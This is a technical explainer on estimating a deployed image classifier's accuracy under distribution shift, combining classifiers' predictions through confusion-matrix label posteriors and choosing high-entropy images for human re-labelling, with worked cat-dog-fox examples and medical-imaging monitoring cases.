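# Estimating an image classifier's accuracy on shifted data by re-labelling the images with the most uncertain labels

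## Why does a deployed classifier's accuracy have to be measured again?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers train it on images that people have labelled, then test it on other labelled images that they kept out of training. The share of these that it labels correctly is its test accuracy. Once in use, the classifier receives images from other cameras, places and years, and its accuracy on them may be quite different. Almost none of these new images are labelled, and people can label some of them to measure the accuracy, but rarely many. One method for making better use of those few labels keeps a probability for each label that a new image might have, and asks people to label the images whose probabilities are most evenly spread.

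### Accuracy on a target population

Three terms fix the problem. The deployed classifier is the model in use, which stays the same throughout. The source data are the labelled images its developers built and tested it on, and the target data are the largely unlabelled images it receives in use. With N target images, its accuracy on them is

a = (number of target images whose predicted label equals the true label) / N.

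Test accuracy is the fraction of source images that the classifier labels correctly. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for falls in accuracy after deployment. They note that if the source and target images came from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on each would be equal in expectation and the test would be unnecessary. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions of images and labels. Under a shift, test accuracy measures performance on a distribution that the classifier is no longer used on.

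The obvious way to check accuracy is to compare predictions with true labels, but these are often unavailable. Pouget and colleagues give several reasons. Experts who could supply the labels may be scarce. The outcome may be unobservable, such as the result of a treatment a patient never had, or it may not be known for years, such as whether someone reoffends.

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply on shifted data. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) took a sequence of 17 classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, and tested them on ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection with more realistic variation. The first classifier was right on 56.5% of the ImageNet images and 7.9% of the ObjectNet ones, and the last on 79.2% and 31.9%. The gain from first to last was similar on both collections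 (22.7 and 24.0 points), so accuracy on ImageNet put these two classifiers in the right order but greatly overstated how often either would be right on ObjectNet. Part of the drop probably comes from the set-up, since the classifiers still chose among 1,000 labels when only the 113 classes shared by the two collections could be correct.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Statisticians distinguish two simple forms of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(image), differs between source and target, but the labelling rule, p(label | image), stays the same. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose films look different, though a film that shows pneumonia still shows pneumonia. If the classifier is right on 95% of films from the old machine and 75% from the new one, its accuracy is 93% when the new machine takes a tenth of the films and 85% when it takes half.

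In label shift, the class frequencies change but the images within each class look as they did before, so p(label) differs while p(image | label) stays the same. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of pneumonia films and 95% of healthy ones. It is right on 93% of films when 5% of patients have pneumonia, but on only 81% in an epidemic when 40% are ill, even though the classifier has not changed. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) gives real examples of shift: a change of scanning equipment or protocol, and the unexpected changes in local disease prevalence during the Covid-19 pandemic.

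Real data seldom show only one kind of shift. ObjectNet's photographs look different from ImageNet's and cover fewer classes, so both covariate shift and label shift are present, although Träuble and colleagues assume covariate shift in their method. The labelling rule can change too. For example, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists revised diagnostic criteria among the causes of declining performance. Without labels from the target data, it is hard to know which of these changes is happening or how much it affects accuracy.

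### The baseline: label a random sample

The simplest remedy makes no assumption about the kind of shift. Draw n target images uniformly at random, have people label them, and count how often the deployed classifier was right. The number of images that people can label is the re-labelling budget, and spending it this way is random selection. If the classifier was right on k of the n images, the estimate is k/n, with standard error

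√(a(1 − a)/n).

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. At an accuracy of 70%, 100 labels give a standard error of 4.6 points, so the margin is about plus or minus 9 points. With 1,000 labels it is about 3 points. Ten times as many labels cut the margin only to about a third, and a margin of one point would take about 8,100 labels. The margin hardly depends on the size of the target dataset, so 1,000 labels do about as well for ten million images as for a hundred thousand.

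People who plan such checks routinely use this arithmetic. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform for chest X-ray software at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. They wanted at least 383 X-rays for each patient group, which corresponds to a margin of error of about five percentage points. They calculated that number with the formula for a single proportion, setting the proportion at 0.5, where a(1 − a) is largest, and correcting slightly for the finite number of X-rays.

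Random selection does worst when errors are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) studies how to estimate a classifier's error rate from one batch of labels under a fixed budget, with random sampling as the baseline for every other design. One of the paper's classifiers, which reads handwritten digits, is wrong on 0.99% of 10,000 test images. A random hundred of those images would contain no errors more than a third of the time. The estimated accuracy would then be 100%, and the formula would give a margin of error of zero, which is wrong.

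Whether a more sophisticated scheme than random selection is worth using depends on the estimator's bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and the true value. Variance measures how much the repetitions scatter around their own average. Random selection has no bias, and with 100 labels at 70% accuracy its variance is 21 squared percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro judge estimators by mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance.

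Suppose the true accuracy is 70% and a scheme's estimates average about 75%, with a standard deviation of only one point. Its mean squared error is 25 + 1 = 26. Its estimates vary much less than those from 100 random labels, but its mean squared error is slightly higher than their 21. It does better than 50 random labels, whose variance is 42. The break-even point is around 81 labels, and it changes with the size of the bias, which the user normally cannot see.

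### Probabilities for labels

Unlike random selection, the schemes designed to beat the baseline use the classifier's predictions on all the images that nobody labels. A small example with cats and dogs introduces the vocabulary.

A label's prior is its probability before any predictions are considered. Träuble and colleagues give every class the same prior when they know nothing about the target data, so each of ten classes gets 0.1.

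A confusion matrix lists, for each true class, the probability that a classifier or a person gives each label. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of cats "cat" and 20% "dog", and 90% of dogs "dog" and 10% "cat".

The posterior is the probability after seeing the evidence, which here is the classifier's prediction. If the prediction is "cat", Bayes' rule raises the probability of a cat from 0.5 to 0.89. If it is "dog", the probability of a dog becomes 0.82. The classifier recognises dogs more often than cats, but its "dog" predictions are less reliable because it also predicts "dog" for a fifth of the cats. An image's label posterior is the distribution over its true label, given all the predictions and human labels so far.

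Entropy measures how uncertain a posterior is. For probabilities p₁, …, p_K it is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, in nats. It is zero when one label is certain. For cat or dog at 0.5 each it is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. It falls to 0.35 after the prediction "cat", but only to 0.47 after "dog". Entropy selection spends the budget on having people label the highest-entropy images, so it would start with the images the classifier called dogs.

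Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Of the images with a 0.89 posterior for "cat", 89 in 100 should be cats. If only 75 are, the posterior is overconfident, and an accuracy estimate that averages such probabilities will be too high. Pouget and colleagues point out that developers who calibrate on source data cannot generally assume calibration on target data. This is the main risk of replacing labels with probabilities, and labelling a random sample of images avoids it.

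### A case where labels are expensive: medical imaging in 2026

Medical-imaging software needs monitoring after authorisation because of distribution shift, although regulators describe it in other terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, notes that acquisition systems, protocols and patient populations change over time and from one clinical site to another. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission on the subject in 2025. On 10 September 2026 the commission recommended continuous real-world monitoring of AI-enabled devices throughout their working life, in place of a single approval, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October, according to the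 MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

Measuring accuracy continuously requires a steady supply of true labels, which in radiology come from specialists. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States and found that the most common check was to compare the software's output with the radiologist's report by hand, after the fact. Lack of resources was one of the main obstacles. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a paper on software that looks for bleeding in the brain, describes annotation by radiologists as laborious. If a radiologist needed three minutes per film, labelling the 1,000 films needed for a three-point margin of error would take 50 hours for one product at one hospital, and the estimate would become outdated as the patients and machines changed. Estimating accuracy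 separately for different groups of patients would multiply the hours.

For some conditions, correct labels take a long time to collect whatever the budget. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, on a meeting held in February 2026, discusses a tool that helps identify inherited eye disease from retinal scans. Each site sees few such patients, and the genetic tests that could confirm a prediction may take a long time.

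Hospitals therefore monitor things that are easier to observe than accuracy. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic in the United States that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these outline organs or process images rather than classify them, but the difficulty is the same. Dashboards track how often each algorithm runs, when it crashes and whether its inputs have changed, but people discover that an output is technically complete and medically useless only by looking at it.

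The platform that Luis and colleagues tested also works without routine true labels. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. One of the signals it tracked was how often human readers accepted the software's findings. At one trust this rate rose over three months, and Luis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers were coming to rely on the software. If they are right, the rise in agreement is not evidence that the software became more accurate. In any re-labelling scheme, the people who label the images should therefore not see the deployed classifier's answer first.

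*Autonomous reporting* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the films that the software has called normal. This would show how often that label is right. Measuring accuracy over all films would also require a sample of the ones that the software flagged.

### The method in outline

The label posterior and the entropy rule come from Träuble and colleagues, who used them to improve the stored labels of a large unlabelled image collection. As better classifiers appeared, they sent the highest-entropy images to the new classifier, with no people involved, and measured how good the stored labels became. The same probabilities can also be used to estimate the deployed classifier's accuracy, but good labels do not guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the most probable label is correct for 95% of images and always matches the deployed classifier's prediction. The classifier's true accuracy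 is then 95%, but if the posterior gives those labels an average probability of only 0.8, the estimate is 80%.

With people as the re-labellers and accuracy as the goal, the method has four steps.

1. Run the deployed classifier on every target image and store its prediction, along with those of any other classifiers at hand.
2. Combine the predictions on each image with the confusion matrices of the classifiers that made them, which gives the image its label posterior.
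3. Rank the images by label entropy and have people label as many from the top as the re-labelling budget allows.
4. Update the posteriors with the human labels, then average, over all target images, the posterior probability that the deployed classifier's prediction is right. This average is the posterior accuracy estimate.

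## How does a distribution over true labels become an accuracy estimate?

Träuble and colleagues fully specify the model behind the label posterior. They did not need to average the posteriors into an accuracy for the deployed classifier, so the formula for doing so requires a short derivation. A three-class toy problem is small enough to work through by hand.

### The label posterior

Träuble and colleagues treat each target image's unobserved true label as a random variable and the classifiers' predictions as evidence about it. They assume that the images are drawn independently from one distribution, so they can run the same calculation separately for each image. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, 1/K for each of the K classes, unless an estimate of the class frequencies in the target data is available to use instead.

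A prediction updates the distribution over true labels through the likelihood, which is the probability of that prediction if the true label is class k. For a single classifier, the likelihood is the confusion-matrix entry π(i, k), where i is the predicted class and k is the true class. If the prediction is "cat", the likelihoods are π(cat, cat), π(cat, dog) and so on for all K classes.

With several classifiers the likelihood has to cover all their predictions jointly, and here the model makes its strongest assumption. Given the true label, the classifiers' predictions are independent:

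P(ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T | true label k) = π₁(ŷ₁, k) × … × π_T(ŷ_T, k),

where ŷₜ is the prediction of classifier t and πₜ its confusion matrix. In words, the cat pictures that one classifier gets wrong are no harder for the next classifier than other cat pictures. If one classifier errs on 20% of cats and another on 30%, both err on 6%. Over the whole collection their predictions can still be strongly correlated, because both depend on the true label. The independence holds only within a class.

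Träuble and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds exactly, since developers usually train such classifiers on the same data. They use it as an approximation to keep the calculation feasible. Without it, fully describing 17 classifiers on 1,000 classes would require a table of 10⁵¹ probabilities for each true class.

Bayes' rule then updates the posterior one prediction at a time. If the next classifier predicts class i,

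new p(k) = π(i, k) × old p(k) / Σⱼ π(i, j) × old p(j).

The numerator multiplies the old probability of class k by the likelihood, and the denominator makes the K probabilities sum to one. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next prediction, and the order of the classifiers doesn't affect the result. The user therefore stores K numbers per image, no matter how many classifiers have run. To estimate accuracy, the user also needs to store the deployed classifier's prediction for each image.

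The confusion matrices come from the source data: for each class, Träuble and colleagues count how often the classifier gave each label. With 1,000 classes a matrix has a million entries, and in their ImageNet experiment they had 25,000 labelled images to estimate it from, about 25 per class. So they took a short cut. They estimated only the diagonal entries π(k, k), which are the classifier's accuracies on each class, and divided the remaining probability equally among the wrong labels:

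π(i, k) = (1 − π(k, k)) / (K − 1), for every i other than k.

A classifier that recognises 80% of a class then has a probability of 0.0002 for each of the 999 wrong labels.

### Cat, dog or fox

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label images as cat, dog or fox, and A is the deployed one. In every class, A is right 80% of the time on source data and B is right 70% of the time. Under the shortcut, each wrong label has probability 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B.

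A predicts "cat" for some image. The prior is equal for cat, dog and fox, and the likelihoods are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively, so the posterior has the same values. The label entropy falls from 1.10 nats, the maximum for three classes, to 0.64.

If B also predicts "cat", the products are 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for cat and 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 for each of the other two classes. Dividing by their sum, 0.59, gives cat a probability of 0.949. The entropy drops to 0.24.

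If B predicts "dog" instead, the products are 0.12 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.015 for fox. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.585 for cat, 0.341 for dog and 0.073 for fox. The entropy is now 0.87, higher than before B's prediction, so more evidence can make a label more uncertain. The last row of the table adds a classifier C, which is as accurate as B and also predicts "dog".

| Predictions | cat | dog | fox | label entropy (nats) |
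|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| A "cat" | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.64 |
| A "cat", B "cat" | 0.949 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.24 |
| A "cat", B "dog" | 0.585 | 0.341 | 0.073 | 0.87 |
| A "cat", B "dog", C "dog" | 0.260 | 0.708 | 0.032 | 0.71 |

The calculation is a weighted vote. A's prediction multiplies the odds of its label against any other label by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and B's multiplies the odds of its own label by 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7. One classifier like B cannot outweigh A, but two that agree can, because 4.7 × 4.7 is about 22, which is more than 8.

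The example also shows what the shortcut loses. Suppose B labels 28% of cats "fox" and only 2% "dog". If A predicts "cat" and B predicts "fox", the full confusion matrix gives cat a probability of 0.72, because B often mistakes cats for foxes. If B predicts "dog" instead, cat gets only 0.16. The shortcut gives 0.585 in both cases.

### Older versions of the model

Träuble and colleagues point out that their posterior is the same as the naive Bayes combiner's, a standard way to pool classifiers. They trace the rule of picking the most probable label back at least to 1982 work by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush.

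The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published essentially the same model in 1979. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The model has since become a standard tool for combining labels from crowds of paid workers. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) states it in a form that covers people, trained models and fixed rules. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, and the annotators' answers are independent given the true label.

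Dawid and Skene obtain the confusion matrices differently from Träuble and colleagues. Dawid and Skene's model estimates the matrices and the true labels together, so it needs no labelled data. The usual algorithm, expectation maximisation, starts from a guess at the matrices and computes every item's label posterior. It then re-estimates the matrices and the class frequencies from those posteriors, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

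*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a version of this idea that infers image labels and the reliability of the workers who labelled the images. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) uses another version to estimate classifiers' error rates, which is close to the purpose here. Both versions choose a single best label for each item in every round, and this simplification considerably affects accuracy estimates.

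Träuble and colleagues ruled out fitting anything to the target data because it would take too much computation. There would also have been too little data to fit full confusion matrices on ImageNet. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of annotations has to grow at least in proportion to the number of entries in the matrices. The matrices for 17 classifiers with 1,000 classes have 17 million entries in total, but the classifiers make only 425,000 predictions on 25,000 target images.

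### Deriving the posterior accuracy estimate

Träuble and colleagues stopped at the labels, so what follows is a derivation from their posterior and not a result of theirs.

Let ŷₙ now stand for the deployed classifier's prediction on target image n, yₙ for the true label and pₙ for the label posterior. In this notation the accuracy is

a = (1/N) Σₙ [ŷₙ = yₙ],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The predictions are known, so the only random quantities are the true labels. The expected value of a bracket is the probability that its statement is true, which is pₙ(ŷₙ), the posterior probability of the label that the deployed classifier predicted. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on one another. Hence

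posterior accuracy estimate = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ(ŷₙ).

The average, over all images, of the posterior probability that the classifier's prediction is correct is the expected accuracy given everything observed so far. If the posteriors are correct, no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error. The average can be right even if the posteriors for individual images are wrong, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Once people have established an image's label, its term in the average becomes 1 if the classifier's prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

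Suppose A and B each predict labels for ten images and agree on seven. For A, those seven images contribute 0.949 each and the other three contribute 0.585 each. The total is 8.4 correct images out of ten, so A's posterior accuracy estimate is 84%.

Average confidence, a closely related estimator already common in model monitoring, replaces pₙ(ŷₙ) with the classifier's own confidence in its prediction. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues show in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under fairly general assumptions, this estimator is unbiased and approaches the true accuracy as the number of images grows.

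The closest published work to the full method, which uses several classifiers and a posterior over true labels, is *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025). Its method draws a true label for each unlabelled item at random from the item's posterior, computes the metric as if the drawn labels were real, and averages over many draws. For accuracy, this average converges to the formula above. The random draws are useful for metrics that are not simple averages over items, such as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

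Shanmugam and colleagues tested their method on five yes-or-no tasks involving hospital records, online comments and molecules. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. Fitting the model to all the classifiers together gave better estimates than fitting it to one at a time. These results are good evidence for averaging over a posterior, but they don't show that it works under distribution shift, because the labelled and unlabelled items came from the same distribution.

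### What moves the estimate

In the toy problem, all the information about the target data comes from comparing the two classifiers. With A alone, every image would contribute 0.80, and the estimate would be 80% whatever the target images looked like. With B added, it depends only on how often the predictions match:

estimate for A = 0.585 + 0.364 × (share of images on which A and B match).

If both classifiers are as accurate on the target data as on the source data, and err independently, their predictions should match on 59% of images (0.8 × 0.7 = 56% where both are right, plus 3% where they make the same mistake). At 59% agreement, the formula returns A's source accuracy of 80%. If agreement falls to 40%, the estimate drops to 73%. The estimate always stays between 58.5% and 94.9%, even if A's true accuracy falls outside that range.

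The reason for the movement is that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) built an estimator on the same intuition and added logical constraints between classes, such as two classes being mutually exclusive. The estimator used no labels, and its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four real data sets.

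If the model predicts a match rate of 59%, an observed rate of 70% would be unremarkable in ten images, but in 10,000 it would mean that some part of the model was wrong. Expectation maximisation reduces such a gap by changing the confusion matrices. If the errors stay evenly spread, its first round raises the estimated accuracy to 84% for A and 77% for B, and further rounds settle at about 86% and 80%, where the expected match rate is 70%. But accuracies of 100% for A and 70% for B, or the reverse, would fit the match rate equally well, so the answer depends on the starting values. Träuble and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping the matrices fixed, which means relying on the source data.

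The posterior also supplies a margin of error. If the images' true labels are independent given the predictions, the variance of the accuracy is

(1/N²) Σₙ pₙ(ŷₙ) × (1 − pₙ(ŷₙ)).

For the ten images, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. For 10,000 images with the same match rate, it is a third of a point, even with no human labels. But the formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the confusion matrices as exact. If a shift has made B less accurate, the probabilities are wrong in the same way on thousands of images, and adding more images does not average out the error.

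### Better labels and better estimates

Using B's predictions raises the estimate of A's accuracy from 80% to 84%, but A's label is still the most probable one whatever B predicts. Scoring A against the most probable labels would therefore give an accuracy of 100%. Versions of Dawid and Skene's algorithm that settle on one label per item risk this error. The 84% estimate depends on keeping the whole distribution, including the 0.415 probability that A is wrong when B's prediction differs from A's.

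The deployed classifier can also be wrong when entropy is low. If three classifiers like B all predicted "dog" where A predicts "cat", the entropy would fall to 0.31, and the probability that A is right would be only 0.07. Such an image would lower the accuracy estimate but still be far down the queue for re-labelling.

A change to the model can even improve the labels while ruining the accuracy estimate. Träuble and colleagues also tried full confusion matrices, adding one to every count so that no entry was zero. With every classifier run on every ImageNet image, this raised the accuracy of the most probable labels from 77.1% with the short cut to 78.7%. Suppose, though, that a classifier recognised 20 of the 25 source images in each class. With the added counts, its diagonal entries are 21/1,025, or about 0.02. The label it predicts is still by far the most probable one, since the other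 classes typically have a count of one against its 21. But there are 999 other classes, and together they take up so much of the probability that the predicted label's posterior is only about 2%. An accuracy estimate from this classifier alone would therefore be about 2%, although the classifier is right 80% of the time. More classifiers would sharpen the posterior but would not make it calibrated.

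### Hard labels and softmax scores

Neural-network classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive scores that sum to one across the classes. Träuble and colleagues keep only the top class, the hard label, mainly because deep networks' scores are known to be unreliable as probabilities. Hard labels also let them combine any classifiers, including those that output no scores.

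The drawback is that the model does not distinguish easy images from hard ones. Every image that A labels "cat" and B labels "dog" gets the same posterior, whether it shows a cat in full daylight or a grey blur. In the toy problem, once both classifiers have run, every image has an entropy of either 0.24 or 0.87. If the predictions differ on 3,000 of 10,000 images and people can label only 100, all 3,000 tie for the highest entropy, and the entropy rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

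Scores would break the ties. Träuble and colleagues tested a simple way to include them, which replaces the likelihood π(i, k) with a mixture

Σᵢ sᵢ × π(i, k),

where sᵢ is the classifier's score for class i. Suppose that A's scores for cat, dog and fox are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The mixture gives cat a posterior of 0.79. With scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 it gives cat 0.45 and dog 0.38. So the two images now stand well apart in the ranking.

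The mixture underestimates accuracy when the classifier's scores are calibrated. A calibrated score already includes the chance that the classifier is wrong, and the confusion matrix counts that chance a second time. An image with a calibrated score of 0.98 for cat should have a posterior of 0.98, but the mixture can never give more than 0.80. With calibrated scores and a true accuracy of 80%, the accuracy estimate is 66%.

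Träuble and colleagues tested only how the mixture affects the labels. With full confusion matrices and every classifier run on every image, using scores raised the accuracy of the most probable labels from 95.9% to 96.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 29.6% on ObjectNet but fell from 78.7% to 77.6% on ImageNet. They attribute the inconsistent results to uncalibrated scores, and expect well-calibrated scores to give more accurate posteriors.

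There are two better ways to use scores. If they are calibrated, and the classes were equally common in the calibration data, we can multiply A's and B's scores class by class and rescale, without a confusion matrix. The other way is to learn from data how the scores are distributed within each class, as Shanmugam and colleagues do. This does not require calibrated scores, because if a classifier gives 0.99 to everything, the learned distribution is concentrated at 0.99. When they estimated performance for separate groups of hospital patients by age, sex and race, their errors were 19% to 42% as large as those from using the 20 labelled cases alone. The errors from Dawid and Skene's model, which uses only hard labels, were 67% to 75% as large. These figures average over four metrics, some of which depend directly on the scores, so the advantage for accuracy may be different.

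Calibration needs labelled data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adjusts the confidences on a labelled validation set until their average matches the real accuracy, then applies the same adjustment to the new images. The paper argues that existing methods of this kind generalise poorly when some classes are rare, as is common in medical imaging, and fits separate parameters for each class. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) also treats the top softmax score as the probability that the prediction is right and averages it over unlabelled data, but it corrects the average with a small labelled sample, so the estimate stays unbiased even when the scores are poorly calibrated.

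## How far can the posterior be trusted before anyone re-labels an image?

Until people label some target images, the posterior accuracy estimate depends only on the classifiers' predictions on the target images and the confusion matrices from the source data. A shift changes the predictions but not the matrices, so when accuracy falls, the estimate may fall by less, stay the same, or even rise.

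### One classifier

In the cat, dog and fox example, classifier A on its own gives an estimate of 80% whatever the target images are, even photographs of furniture. Entropy also gives no basis for choosing which images to re-label, because it is the same for every image.

With unequal class accuracies the estimate does move, but sometimes in the wrong direction. The earlier classifier recognises 80% of cats and 90% of dogs, so when the two are equally common, its accuracy and the estimate are both 85%. If the target images are all cats, accuracy drops to 80% but the estimate rises to 87.5%. The estimate rises because the classifier predicts "cat" for 80% of the images, and a "cat" prediction has a higher posterior (0.89) than a "dog" prediction (0.82). The error comes from still using a prior in which half the images are dogs.

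This error has a remedy if the shift is pure label shift. In that case the confusion matrix stays the same, as Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out, because the images within each class look as they did before. One can then work back from the predictions to the class frequencies:

share of cats = (share of "cat" predictions − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1).

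Here the result is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1, so every image is a cat. Replacing the 50:50 prior with this one gives a posterior accuracy estimate of 80%, which is correct.

### Two classifiers

With B added, the estimate for A falls with the match rate, from 80% when A and B match on 59% of images to about 73% when they match on 40%. But it falls too little when accuracy drops a long way. Suppose A and B each recognise only 30% of every class in the target data, with independent and evenly spread errors. Their predictions then match on 33.5% of images, and the estimate for A is 71%. Even if they never matched, the estimate would be 58.5%, because A is still the more reliable classifier according to the stored matrices wherever the two differ. The estimate is therefore at least 28.5 points above the true accuracy of 30%. Adding a third classifier C, as accurate as B on the source data, lowers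 the minimum estimate to 26%, but only if B and C agree with each other and disagree with A on every image. If C's accuracy has also dropped to 30%, the estimate is 66%.

The match rate also doesn't show which classifier has got worse. A rate of 42.5% is equally consistent with A dropping to 50% while B stays the same and with B dropping to 46% while A stays the same. The estimate for A is 74% in both cases.

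### Confusion matrices that no longer hold

Real shifts can be as large as the one in this example. If we used confusion matrices from ImageNet and no other classifier to estimate the ObjectNet accuracy of the last classifier in Träuble and colleagues' sequence, the posterior estimate would probably be near 79%, more than 40 points too high.

More detailed matrices do not solve this. Träuble and colleagues compared the diagonal shortcut with full matrices, again adding one to every count. They ran the 17 classifiers in turn, each on a fixed share of the images, those with the highest entropy, and kept the most probable label for every image. The table gives the percentage of final labels that were correct.

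| Share of images each new classifier ran on | ImageNet, diagonal | ImageNet, full | ObjectNet, diagonal | ObjectNet, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.3 | 76.4 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| 30% | 78.1 | 78.9 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| 50% | 77.8 | 79.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| 100% | 77.1 | 78.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 |

On ImageNet the full matrices gained about one point. On ObjectNet they gained almost nothing, perhaps because the classes that a classifier confuses in ImageNet photographs do little to predict its mistakes in other photographs. These figures concern only the labels, and the added counts can still make the accuracy estimate badly wrong, as in the earlier example where the estimate was 2%.

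The added counts also weaken the evidence from each prediction, which sometimes affected the labels too. Träuble and colleagues tried a cautious rule that changes a stored label only when the posterior has moved strongly towards another one. When each new classifier ran on 10% of the images, full matrices lowered label accuracy from 75.2% to 73.3% on ImageNet and from 17.2% to 14.9% on ObjectNet. When every classifier ran on every ImageNet image, full matrices raised label accuracy from 77.0% to 78.2% and halved the number of times a correct label became a wrong one.

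In the ImageNet column for diagonal matrices, label accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.1% as each classifier's share of the images rose from 30% to 100%. If a posterior is right, extra predictions cannot lower the expected accuracy of the most probable label. The decline is therefore evidence that the posterior was wrong even without shift, on images like those used to estimate the matrices.

Träuble and colleagues mainly blamed inaccurate matrices. When they estimated full matrices from the same images they then used to evaluate the labels, the decline almost disappeared. This test is optimistic, though, because the counts included each image's true label. It also does not rule out the other cause they suspected, the assumption that the classifiers err independently.

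### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

As an extreme case of shared errors, suppose someone adds an exact copy of A as a second classifier. Because the copy always agrees with A, the posterior of the predicted label rises from 0.80 to 0.97. Adding another copy as a third classifier raises it to 0.996. The accuracy estimate is then 99.6%, although A is still right 80% of the time. The label entropy is 0.03 nats on every image, including the fifth that A gets wrong. If any other images in the collection had more varied predictions, A's mistakes would be at the bottom of the queue for re-labelling.

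Developers rarely deploy exact copies, but classifiers with shared training data can have the same problem in a milder form. One could test the assumption of independence by measuring conditional mutual information, the amount that one classifier's prediction reveals about another's once the true label is known. If the assumption holds, this amount is zero. Träuble and colleagues decided against the test because it needs many labelled images, and because independence between every pair of classifiers would still not guarantee independence among all 17.

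Shanmugam and colleagues reported that the average correlation between classifiers in their five yes-or-no tasks ranged from 0.53, for predicting whether a patient would return to the emergency department, to 0.93, for predicting whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. The nine admission classifiers were three kinds of model, each with three random starting points, and all were right about 74% of the time. Two such classifiers would be somewhat correlated even if they erred independently, because they predict the same outcome, but the correlation between their yes-or-no answers would be only about 0.23.

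Hospital admission was also where Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes independent errors, did worst. Its accuracy estimates were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 7.3 for scoring the classifiers on 20 labelled cases. With 100 labelled cases, its error was still 17.8 points. Since the classifiers agreed so often, its estimates were presumably too high, somewhere above 90%.

The model's errors on the other four tasks were between 4 and 5 points, which isn't very reassuring because the classifiers were right on roughly 90% to 98% of cases, leaving little room for overestimation. For example, the true accuracy for predicting critical outcomes was about 94%, so no overestimate could exceed about 6 points, and the model's average error was 4.4.

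### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Better modelling of shared errors would still leave a more basic problem, which is that different accuracies can produce the same prediction counts. Suppose the classifier that recognises 80% of cats and 90% of dogs predicts "cat" for 35% of the target images. If the confusion matrix still holds, 36% of the images are cats and the accuracy is 86%. But if the classes are equally common and a new camera has made cats harder to recognise, so that the classifier now finds only 60% of them, it would also predict "cat" for 35% of the images, and its accuracy would be 75%.

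In general, the images alone cannot show how far the posterior can be trusted. Any estimator without labels is a calculation on images and predictions. Suppose two target sets have the same images and predictions, but every prediction is right in one set and wrong in the other. The estimator must return the same number for both, so it is off by at least 50 points on one of them. Shanmugam and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Saurabh Garg and colleagues with the general result that estimating accuracy on unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the nature of the shift.

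An assumption about the shift can rule out some of these possibilities. Assuming label shift rules out the new camera in the cat example, and the predictions then determine the accuracy. Assuming covariate shift rules out a change in the labelling rule. This is enough if the target images resemble some of the source images, because we can check how the classifier did on those. If the target images resemble none of the source images, even a fixed labelling rule gives no information about the classifier's mistakes.

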